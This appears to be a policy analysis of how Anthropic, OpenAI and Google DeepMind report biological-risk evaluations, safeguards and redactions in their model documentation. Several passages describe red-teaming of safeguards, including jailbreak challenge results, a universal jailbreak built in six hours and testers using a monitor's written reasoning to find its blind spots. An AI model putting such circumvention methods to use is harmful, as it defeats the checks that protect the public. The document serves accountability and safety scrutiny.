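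Even with all of this information, a reader couldn't convert 59% into a probability of an attack. SecureBio, which helped create the test, calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question in its *2025 in Review*. The extra information would still let the reader avoid some mistakes, such as concluding from two identical scores that o3 was no better than o1.

### The 2026 cards

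The STREAM scores are a snapshot of spring 2025, and all three companies have released several models since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but much coarser. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven experts to grade nine companies. One of the index's 37 indicators covers dangerous capability evaluations, including those for biological and chemical weapons. For this indicator, the institute summarises the tests, methods and conclusions in each company's card.

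The index's experts graded whole domains, so there is no separate grade for biology reporting or for this indicator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in the risk assessment domain, which also covers outside testing and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws).

The summaries can also be too generous. The Future of Life Institute said in its previous edition that the Gemini 2.5 Pro card included human and expert baselines. Reed and colleagues found that the card's chemistry and biology benchmark results were compared only with those of other Gemini models. They are more likely to be right about those benchmarks, because they checked each one and invited Google DeepMind to object.

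Still, the newest edition has enough detail to roughly check three STREAM items against the cards for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The companies do fairly well on the first item, the model version. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI released the same versions they had put through their final safety tests. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests but described the changes. For full marks under STREAM, Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how much the changes affected the model's abilities.

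Comparisons with people are now common, but they use different baselines. The GPT-5.5 card alone uses three kinds of expert baseline: the individual median, the panel consensus, and the 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists. OpenAI used the last of these, a score of 36.4%, on a test with three questions about each of 52 procedures. That is roughly the third-best score in the group. "Better than the experts" could mean better than an ordinary expert on one test and better than nearly all of them on another. Anthropic also compared Opus 4.7 with experts. For its red-teaming scenarios, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with what people could find on the web, which is closer to measuring uplift but doesn't show how the model ranks against a specialist.

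The public cards have improved less in describing the evidence that would have changed a company's decision. OpenAI did set numerical thresholds in advance for the tests most relevant to its Critical level, including 50% on the protein-binding task, and GPT-5.5 fell below them. Readers can therefore see some of the results that would have worried OpenAI, an improvement on the o3 report. But thresholds for individual tests don't establish how many worrying results OpenAI would have needed to classify the model as Critical.

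Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave reasons that are harder to turn into a test. Anthropic's experts found that Opus 4.7 was good at combining published research but weak when a task needed a new approach, and that it required "significant guidance" in catastrophic scenarios. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro's instructions for critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough to reach its threshold. Both judgments could be sound, but readers can't tell how much less guidance or more detail would have reversed them. The index recommends that all three companies make the thresholds in their safety policies more measurable.

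Readers can fill some of the gaps from outside testers' own publications. SecureBio has disclosed that it had two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The model beat all of SecureBio's expert scores on fixed question sets. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* discloses that OpenAI switched off its biology filters for that model's tests too. Under STREAM's single-document rule, OpenAI's cards would get no credit for any of this information unless OpenAI repeated it there, but readers can still use it to learn how long the testers had and whether the filters were on.

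Expert judgment and laboratory trials are harder to report well than benchmarks. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.7 drew on red-teaming by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes preliminary results from a laboratory uplift trial by Panoplia Laboratories. STREAM offers only provisional advice on reporting uplift trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. It recommends that researchers explain how they designed the task, whether specialists helped, and what the trial couldn't measure. For example, a trial that lasts a few days can't show what a novice might learn in months.

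## What does Anthropic publish, and what does it share privately?

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. Since February 2026 it has also published risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. These also cover its safeguards and the models that only its staff use. Before the first risk report, Anthropic described its biology safeguards in a separate report.

People inside the company have read fuller versions of all these documents. It is harder to establish which outsiders have.

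### The Claude Opus 4 documents

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which adds stronger security and misuse filters. According to the *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for these protections, but couldn't rule it out.

Staff tested several versions of each model during training, including some that had not been trained to refuse requests. Some versions did better on weapons tests and others on hacking, so Anthropic compiled every version's scores in an internal capabilities report. It gave the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (who oversees its safety policy), the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

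Unless otherwise stated, the public card gives results only for the version Anthropic released. Suppose an early version scored 70% on a biology test and the released version scored 60%. The board could see both scores, while the public would see only the lower one. The released version's score is the right one for judging what customers can get, but the highest score is a better guide to what the underlying model might do with more effort, and publishing it would hardly help an attacker.

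In its account of the release decision, Anthropic mentions governments only as partners who will help validate its security measures, and doesn't specify what they receive. Anthropic later described giving models and details of its safeguards to CAISI and UK AISI, but neither account shows whether either of them read the capabilities report.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the safeguards for Opus 4, opens with a notice that the public version is redacted. The internal version has more detail on proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that staff were still refining. The notice doesn't link these reasons for redaction to particular passages.

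Incompleteness is a weak reason to keep an analysis secret, because a company can publish early results with a warning. Anthropic did this in the same document, in an appendix of preliminary results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak.

The safeguards report also describes how Anthropic expects an attack to work. A novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so the company worries most about a universal jailbreak, one that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours.

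These figures come from questions about chemical weapons and from earlier filters than the ones Anthropic deployed. The deployed filters were smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. A reader who remembered only the 50 hours would be too confident in the deployed filters.

### New rules on redaction and review

Later in 2025, Anthropic handled redactions more strictly in a pilot risk report about sabotage by its own models. Anthropic (2025) redacted text if it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit didn't justify. The company showed all of this text to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

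This check is more useful than only asking a reviewer whether the conclusion is right, because a reviewer might agree that the risk is low and still think Anthropic had removed an embarrassing passage without good reason.

Anthropic changed its rules the following year. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, one internal team wrote the capabilities report and another criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision. The policy also required the assessment behind the 2025 safeguards report.

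Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made risk reports central to the policy. One set of provisions covers publication and redactions, and another covers external review, including how Anthropic selects reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, kept this structure. The updated policy requires Anthropic to disclose redactions in its public risk reports, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

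A visible redaction is better than a silent one because readers at least know that something is missing and can ask who has seen it. But requiring Anthropic to mark each redaction doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to supply the missing material.

### What the February 2026 report added

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has one chapter on known chemical and biological weapons and another on novel ones. Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low but not negligible" for known weapons and as low, with substantial uncertainty, for novel ones.

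The chapter on known weapons brings together the evidence for giving Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 different protections. In an uplift trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. The average was 63%, plus or minus 13 points, with Opus 4, and 42%, plus or minus 11, with Sonnet 4. Anthropic gives its threshold for ASL-3 as an uplift of 2.8 times, which works out as:

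2.8 × 25% = 70%

If the 25% is exact, the range for Opus 4 is 50% to 76%, which includes the threshold, and the range for Sonnet 4 is 31% to 53%, which is well below it. This fits Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stronger safeguards than Sonnet 4 as a precaution. The threshold is also an achievable score, unlike the fivefold uplift that puzzled Ho and Berg. In its table, Anthropic doesn't explain how these two figures are related, give the number of participants, or specify whether the margins are confidence intervals.

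Anthropic had not run this trial on the report's main subject, the newer Claude Opus 4.6. The company reserves such expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the result could show that weaker safeguards are enough. That is a sensible way to choose safeguards, since Opus 4.6 was going to get the stronger ones anyway. But it means that even the unredacted report has no result from this trial showing how much Opus 4.6 helped.

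The evidence on novel weapons is harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a set of SecureBio questions about engineering harmless organisms, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs, but Anthropic calls this test a weak signal. In a trial on reconstructing a difficult virus, experts using the model made an average of 5.6 critical errors, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic had decided would be enough to rule out the dangerous ability.

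In another trial, experts were asked to write detailed reports on new biological workflows. Anthropic reported that no example was "uniformly concerning for all experts", though some experts found some examples concerning. The quoted statement would be true even if the same report had alarmed nine out of ten reviewers. Anthropic could have said how many reviewers there were and how many found each report concerning without describing any biology.

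Some of the information missing from the public system cards did not exist privately either. Anthropic admits that it had not yet developed detailed threat models showing which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons. It was also unsure how to translate test scores into real-world risk, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

The February report also includes safeguard details that a reader wouldn't normally expect in a system card. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the biology filters. Anthropic was also willing to serve models without the filters, on isolated networks, to US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearance. These users are customers rather than testers, so a government's access to an unfiltered model doesn't show that it is evaluating it.

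### Where the February redactions fall

Anthropic marks seven passages in the chapter on known weapons as shortened and three items as removed. It also removed an appendix to the report.

| Place in the report | What Anthropic removed | Reason given at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemptions from the filters | Part of two passages | Public safety |
| Bug bounty | Part of one passage | Public safety |
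| Monitoring of online threats | Part of one passage | Public safety |
| Section 4.5.2.8, among the safeguards | The whole section, including its title | Public safety |
| Changes to safeguards since 2025 | Part of one item, and all of another | Public safety for the first, none for the second |
| Evidence about jailbreaks | Part of one passage | Public safety |
| Other ways an attacker might get help | Part of the sixth, and all of the seventh | Public safety for the sixth, none for the seventh |
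| Appendix 7.7 | The title and contents | None in the contents list |

The redaction marks don't show how much text is missing. A footnote reading "some content redacted" could stand for a single number or several paragraphs. In the contents list, the only sign of missing text is that the numbering skips from section 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9.

All ten redaction marks in the chapter are in the passages about safeguards and ways around them, and none are in the table of biology results. Any extra information an official got from the unredacted chapter would therefore probably be mostly about the safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 account of its work with the two governments was also mostly about safeguards.

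A table without redaction marks may still be incomplete, because Anthropic marks only what it removed from the report. Individual participants' scores, the grading scheme and the test questions could have been left out from the start, and a government tester who wanted them would then need more than the unredacted report.

The redactions also weaken the public argument that the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and it concludes that its own report does so. In that argument, Anthropic considers eight ways for an attacker to get sustained help. The seventh is redacted, and the public knows only that Anthropic thinks it is less likely than a publicly known jailbreak. Anthropic may have a good reason to hide it,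 but only someone who has seen it can judge the full argument.

METR had that kind of access to a different document, Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its reviewers read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, as METR discloses in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The updated review covers the February report's chapter on automated research, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public chapter. METR's access to the sabotage report shows that outside review of redacted text is practical, but it is not evidence about the biology chapters.

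Anthropic left some unflattering information unredacted, including that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks found through its bug bounty and outside testing. It also said it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025, which was better than its earlier forecast that one might be available on up to one day in five.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report describes an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Anthropic issues system cards when it releases models, so the public would naturally learn about a model like this from a risk report. Model 2 had not been through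 all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk its models posed at the time, from very low to low, because it had since discovered that its biology filters were not running on contractors' conversations. Anthropic says the February report had not considered those contractor platforms at all. The unredacted version presumably had the same gap, so an official who read it would have been misled in the same way as the public.

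In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the new report and thought Anthropic had disclosed several embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. His opinion of the company improved slightly, on the assumption that it wasn't silently omitting the worst ones.

He was less impressed by its estimate of the risk from novel weapons. In February, Anthropic had said only that a catastrophe would require several individually unlikely events. In August it put numbers on them. As Mowshowitz summarises the figures, each well-resourced group has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to make such a weapon, and each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success. A successful weapon then has a 5% to 20% chance of being used in a decade, deliberately or by accident. For one group making one attempt, the extremes are:

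0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500

Mowshowitz reports overall estimates ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Each end of that range is ten times the corresponding figure for one group, which would fit an assumption of about ten groups.

Mowshowitz objects that states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. He also thinks the estimated chance of accidental release is too low given the historical record. Anthropic's own highest estimate is 400 times its lowest. Most of that uncertainty is about what governments and other groups would do, which no biology test of a model can resolve.

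### Claude's review of the draft

Anthropic had a Claude model check the August draft. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew, or redacted too much. The check took 24 minutes.

The review began by acknowledging a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing a report about Claude models. It called the material candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

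- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), when it could have published an abstract version.

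The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the alignment risk rating. Anthropic published the review, called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. Anthropic left the incident redacted. Mowshowitz says it belongs in section 2.23.1.2 and might be worse than the failures Anthropic did disclose.

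The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise, because Anthropic would have found it easier to publish a review without them. The third criticism is also specific enough for an outside reviewer to follow up. But none of the three is about biology, so the review gives the public little reason to trust the biology redactions in particular.

Mythos 5's review of the report has obvious weaknesses as a check on Anthropic. The company trained the model, chose what it could see, wrote the question and decided whether to publish the answer. If training had given Mythos 5 the same blind spots as the report, the review would probably have missed them. Readers also can't tell how many problems the model overlooked in 24 minutes. Anthropic could measure this by planting known omissions in a draft and counting how many the model finds, but the company would still control the process even if the model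 did well.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to call for an external review of the August report, but The Next Web and Mowshowitz both point out that it had not. An external review would have been a stronger check because an outside reviewer, unlike Claude, could publish a disagreement without Anthropic's help. Mowshowitz says the Trust should at least ask for one next time.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

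Between the two risk reports, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, according to The Next Web, the company reported that its models may give these attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

The same evidence can meet one definition but not the other. Suppose three specialists normally need a year to solve a design problem. With a model, they finish in six months, but two of them can't solve it without the third, even with the model. The model has helped significantly by halving the time, but it would probably fall below the new threshold because it hasn't replaced the third specialist.

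Anthropic's February evidence looks similar to this example. Experts who tested Opus 4.6 called it a force multiplier for the speed and breadth of research, but found that it didn't consistently produce new biological ideas. It also invented citations and had trouble telling promising ideas from implausible ones. Readers could argue about whether this was significant help under the old definition, but it more clearly wasn't under the new one.

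There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Anthropic argues in its summaries of the autumn models that developing new weapons takes rare expertise and judgement. If the shortage of experts stops most groups, a model that only makes existing experts faster is less alarming than one that replaces them. "Significantly help" is also vague, since a good search engine might significantly help a biologist.

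Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a sensible scenario to put first, but worries that Anthropic will now consider only that one. A group might already have experts but lack something else. He also objects to companies changing thresholds as their models approach them. A threshold is meant to commit a company before it has a model it wants to release. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to add safeguards when a model seems dangerous without crossing it.

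Claude Opus 5.5 fits the second half of that prediction, since Anthropic gave it broader biology restrictions while judging it to be below CB-2. This makes the new wording less worrying in practice, but it also makes the threshold less informative, because readers can no longer infer which safeguards a model has from its being below CB-2.

The wording of CB-2 also affects the cards for smaller models, because Anthropic often classifies a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In the autumn, Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5.5 below CB-2 partly because it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. It did the same for Claude Haiku 5.5 because that model was weaker in this area than both. These comparisons save a lot of testing, but if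 Anthropic were wrong about Opus 5.5, or if it went back to the old definition, it would have to reconsider the other two as well.

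## What does OpenAI publish, and what does it share privately?

OpenAI puts its biology results in internal reports, then publishes a shorter account of them in a system card, a process described in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework doesn't provide for periodic risk reports like Anthropic's, so outsiders depend mostly on the cards.

### From test scores to a release decision

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI.

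The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. It considers how good the tests were as well as the scores.

When a model reaches a threshold, staff also need a Safeguards Report. The report describes how the model could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It matches safeguards to each path to harm, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need little new safeguard testing.

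The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for its advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI doesn't promise to publish either report or give it to any government. Even employees can request only a summary of the results and recommendations, with limits on highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to describe publicly what it tested, the capability evaluations in each risk category, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive information. If the model is beyond the High capability threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

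The framework doesn't require OpenAI to mark what it leaves out the way Anthropic did in its February risk report. If a Safeguards Report covered six ways of misusing a model and OpenAI published a summary that discussed four, the summary would look complete.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it includes so little about how sure OpenAI must be, and that it barely covers the tests. Readers would have to look for details on both in the system cards, which makes the cards more important.

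In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It uses the same biology thresholds but renames High as Tier 2 and Critical as Tier 3. OpenAI also says that it documents why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This is close to a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's mind, which Reed and colleagues couldn't find in the 2025 cards. However, OpenAI could document this without publishing it.

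### The seven tests in the GPT-5.5 card

The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 includes seven in-house biology tests. OpenAI presents the results of the first four in charts. The exact scores given below for those four come from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published six weeks later, which compares a specialised biology model with GPT-5.5. These scores could differ slightly from the April results if OpenAI reran the tests.

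| Test | GPT-5.5 | Comparison or threshold | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | 53.7% | Median expert: 22.1% | A clear description of the answer format |
| Published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 37.3% | Expert consensus: 54% | The experts' individual scores |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 78.3% | Expert consensus: 80% | The number of questions, and how OpenAI handled refusals |
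| Unpublished laboratory procedures (156 questions) | 44.1% | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | A written conclusion |
| General biochemistry | 32.32% | Threshold: a 30-point gain on GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97% | A reason for choosing 30 points |
| Protein binding | 0.4% | Threshold: 50% | The marking rule |
| DNA design | 13.82% | Threshold: beating free software 80% of the time | A reason for choosing 80% |

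Reading the two cards together makes the virology result easier to interpret. In April, OpenAI labelled the test multiple-choice, which could mean choosing one answer. In June, it specified a format with several correct answers. The experts scored 22.1% on this harder format. If GPT-5.5 also took that version, it scored about 2.4 times as high as the median expert, and the comparison is fairer than the one readers could make for o3.

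For the test on published procedures, OpenAI converted multiple-choice questions into ones that require short written answers. The results have no margins of error, but with 108 questions, the plausible range for GPT-5.5 is roughly 28% to 46%. That whole range is below the experts' 54%, so the missing margin probably doesn't matter much here. GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses about ten times as much computing power to answer, scored 36.7%.

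#### Refusals on the tacit knowledge test

The tacit knowledge test covers things people usually learn from colleagues or from their own failed experiments. OpenAI created it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published it. Models sometimes refused to answer, so OpenAI reports both the original scores and scores that count every refusal as a success. When OpenAI compares the models with the experts, it says it "excluded" refusals, which could be a third way of scoring them.

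Suppose a model faces 60 questions, answers 42 correctly and refuses 6. Its original score is 70%. If OpenAI drops the refused questions, the score is 42 out of 54, or 78%. If it counts them as successes, the score is 80%, the same as the experts' score. Readers need to know which method OpenAI used, especially when the model's score is as close to the experts' as 78.3% is to 80%.

It is also odd that refusals were a problem, because OpenAI says in its framework that its tests are meant to use a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. The GPT-5.5 card doesn't specify which version took each in-house biology test.

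GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, just above the experts' score. OpenAI reports this result in one sentence but leaves it out of the chart and draws no conclusion from it.

#### Crossing an indicative threshold

Scientists based the questions about unpublished procedures on realistic mistakes in protocols they had used. GPT-5.5 scored 44.1%, which is above OpenAI's indicative threshold, the 80th-percentile expert's score. But in the text accompanying the chart, OpenAI doesn't say whether the model crossed the threshold or what follows if it did.

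One innocent explanation is that another sign of High ability would not have changed the safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High, as it had treated GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI could have added a sentence explaining this, which would have been useful and harmless.

The biochemistry test has a different weakness, because its threshold applies to the gain over the previous model, not to the score itself. GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 points and GPT-5.5 Pro gained 8.29. Three successive models could each gain 20 points, taking the score from 31% to 91%, without triggering the further investigation that OpenAI promises for a 30-point gain.

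#### A score below chance

The protein-binding result is the strangest in the card. Only one of the five proteins in each task binds to the target, and OpenAI labels the score "pass@4", which usually means that the model succeeds if at least one of four attempts is right. Picking one protein at random each time would then succeed in:

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of cases

GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. A threshold of 50% would also make little sense if guessing could beat it, so the model probably wasn't just choosing one protein from five. OpenAI didn't tell the model how many of the proteins would bind, and may have required it to name the exact set. Guessing among the 31 possible sets would still succeed about 12% of the time over four attempts.

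A score this far below chance suggests that the model kept making the same kind of mistake. Other software had rated all five proteins as promising, so GPT-5.5 may usually have named several of them. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better, at 3.46%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored zero despite its larger computing budget.

None of these models came near the threshold, and a model that could reliably tell which proteins bind should have scored much higher. But OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.5 has "minimal capability" would be more convincing if it also published the marking rule and described the wrong answers, which it could do without publishing any of the proteins.

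In the DNA design test, OpenAI gave the model 550 tasks and compared its designs with those of a freely available program. GPT-5.5 won 13.82% of the time, so an attacker would generally do better on this narrow task with the free program. This comparison is a sensible way to think about uplift, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help someone use the program.

#### The missing overall judgement

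OpenAI does not explain what the seven results show together. For cybersecurity, it states in the card that GPT-5.5 is High "but below Critical" and explains what evidence rules out the higher level. For biology, it states only that it is treating the model as High. OpenAI says offensive capabilities probably require the kind of knowledge that the protein test measures, so the two design tests presumably support a judgement that GPT-5.5 is below Critical, but OpenAI does not make that argument in the card.

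The card also summarises outside work by SecureBio and by CAISI, which found no broad increase in relevant biological abilities over a version of GPT-5 with refusals removed. These summaries add evidence about the model but don't explain how OpenAI weighed its own results.

### Evidence about the safeguards

The GPT-5.5 system card gives much less space to biology safeguards than to biology tests. Expert red-teamers found that sustained jailbreaking could make the model itself fail. A separate classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks, and the final system blocked every serious one that the testers found and verified.

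OpenAI doesn't disclose how many people took part, how long they spent or how many jailbreaks they found. The result also covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Readers learn very little about how hard it would be to find another jailbreak, because OpenAI could have written the same paragraph after a day of testing or a year.

OpenAI has been more specific before. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first product it treated as High in biology. For that release and for GPT-5 the following month, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns. The GPT-5.5 card refers readers to the GPT-5 card for a description of the biology safeguards. This avoids repetition, but readers can't tell how much of the older evidence still applies to a more capable model.

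The cybersecurity part of the GPT-5.5 card is more specific too. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber question OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. These details are unflattering, but they give readers a much better idea of how strong the safeguards are without revealing how the jailbreak works.

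OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company is withholding details that could help people get around its safeguards. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a classifier's blind spots, but a poor one for withholding the number of hours.

OpenAI also discloses that an internal version of the cybersecurity material informed the Safety Advisory Group's decision, but it doesn't say this about biology. A fuller biology document probably exists, because the framework requires a Safeguards Report for a High model, but OpenAI could have reused an older one.

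### GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model built for biology

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should be a good test of OpenAI's reporting, because biology is the model's whole purpose. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data and released it to approved organisations in June 2026. OpenAI trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 might refuse, while still refusing malicious requests that would meaningfully help with weapons. OpenAI doesn't use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produces them, so the main safeguard is deciding who gets access.

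In some ways the Rosalind card is easier to use. OpenAI gives exact scores for all six risk tests and compares Rosalind with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. It also states that Rosalind met the threshold for High and fell below Critical, a firmer statement than any in the biology section of the GPT-5.5 card.

But OpenAI leaves the human scores out of the Rosalind card, so the card shows only modest improvements on another AI model. Compared with the human scores in the GPT-5.5 card, Rosalind's 81.1% on tacit knowledge beats the expert consensus of 80%, and its 53.3% on unpublished procedures is well above the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%. OpenAI had already published these baselines, so neither hazard nor commercial secrecy explains why they are missing.

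The general biochemistry test is also missing. It measures whether a new model has made a large jump in basic knowledge, which extra training in biology might produce. OpenAI doesn't explain why it dropped the test. Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 by between 1.2 and 7.4 points on all four benchmarks that OpenAI used to demonstrate the model's benefits to researchers. A large jump therefore seems unlikely, but the dropped test was the one with a preset limit on improvement.

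OpenAI says that Rosalind matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, but its own tables show that Rosalind also scored slightly lower on published procedures (36.4% against 37.3%) and on DNA design (13.64% against 13.82%). These gaps are small enough that they could be noise, and OpenAI may have counted them as ties, but readers can't confirm this without margins of error.

OpenAI mentions no outside testing of Rosalind, by a government or anyone else. Some government bodies can apply to use the model for work such as biodefence, but only as customers. The lack of any reported outside testing is less worrying than it would be for ChatGPT, because Rosalind's release is limited and an attacker would first have to get through the vetting. Public confidence therefore depends heavily on that vetting. OpenAI publishes its criteria, but not how many organisations have applied,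 been accepted or lost access.

### What UK AISI and CAISI received

OpenAI's most detailed account of sharing biology material concerns UK AISI, which began testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the institute received:

- prototypes of safeguard systems that OpenAI had not released
- "helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed
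- internal policy guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- test conditions in which OpenAI had switched off particular safeguards, including account bans

An outsider who sends a suspicious message normally learns only whether it got through, but UK AISI could also read why the monitor had allowed it and use that explanation to look for similar mistakes. Testers could also switch off one safeguard at a time to find out whether a stronger filter was blocking what a weaker one missed. OpenAI points out that real attackers wouldn't have these advantages, so they would find it much harder to discover some of the failures the institute found.

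The two sides also met about once a week, and OpenAI built custom test configurations in response to the results. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged the collaboration and directed readers to OpenAI's account, but that doesn't independently confirm every item on the list.

Nearly everything on the list helps testers judge the safeguards. The helpful-only models could also be used to measure biological ability, but OpenAI says the institute was trying to find universal jailbreaks. The only written document OpenAI names is the policy guidance, which defines misuse and doesn't include models' results on biology tests.

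OpenAI is less specific about CAISI. It says that by September 2025 the centre had been evaluating its models' chemical and biological abilities, among other things, for more than a year, but it doesn't say what material came with the models. On that point, the GPT-5.5 card adds only that CAISI tested two versions of the model, one with fewer refusals. The card mentions UK AISI only in connection with cybersecurity, so it doesn't show whether UK AISI's biology work continued for that model.

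OpenAI has documented giving UK AISI unusually deep access to its safeguards and giving both institutes access to less restricted models. Neither the 2025 account nor the GPT-5.5 card mentions OpenAI giving either institute a Capabilities Report, a Safeguards Report or a fuller set of biology results, though it may have done so without announcing it.

The difference matters for a result like the protein-binding score. CAISI could ask GPT-5.5 its own questions about proteins, but to find out why the model scored 0.4%, it would need OpenAI's proprietary dataset, the marking rule and the model's answers. An outsider might see such evidence under the framework, because the Safety Advisory Group can ask independent experts for an opinion on the material it receives. But the group doesn't have to ask, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish what the experts say.

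## What does Google DeepMind publish, and what does it share privately?

Google DeepMind publishes a short model card for each new Gemini model and, for some of them, a longer safety report. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes cards as a source of "essential information", such as a model's known limitations and safety performance. The longer report covers the tests Google ran under its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that defines its critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page says the reports contain its full results and the cards summarise them. In July 2026 the page listed only one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro, though Google had published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February.

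### The Gemini 4 Argon documents

Google DeepMind's newest card and safety report cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. The card has 14 pages and the report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has 217, as Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

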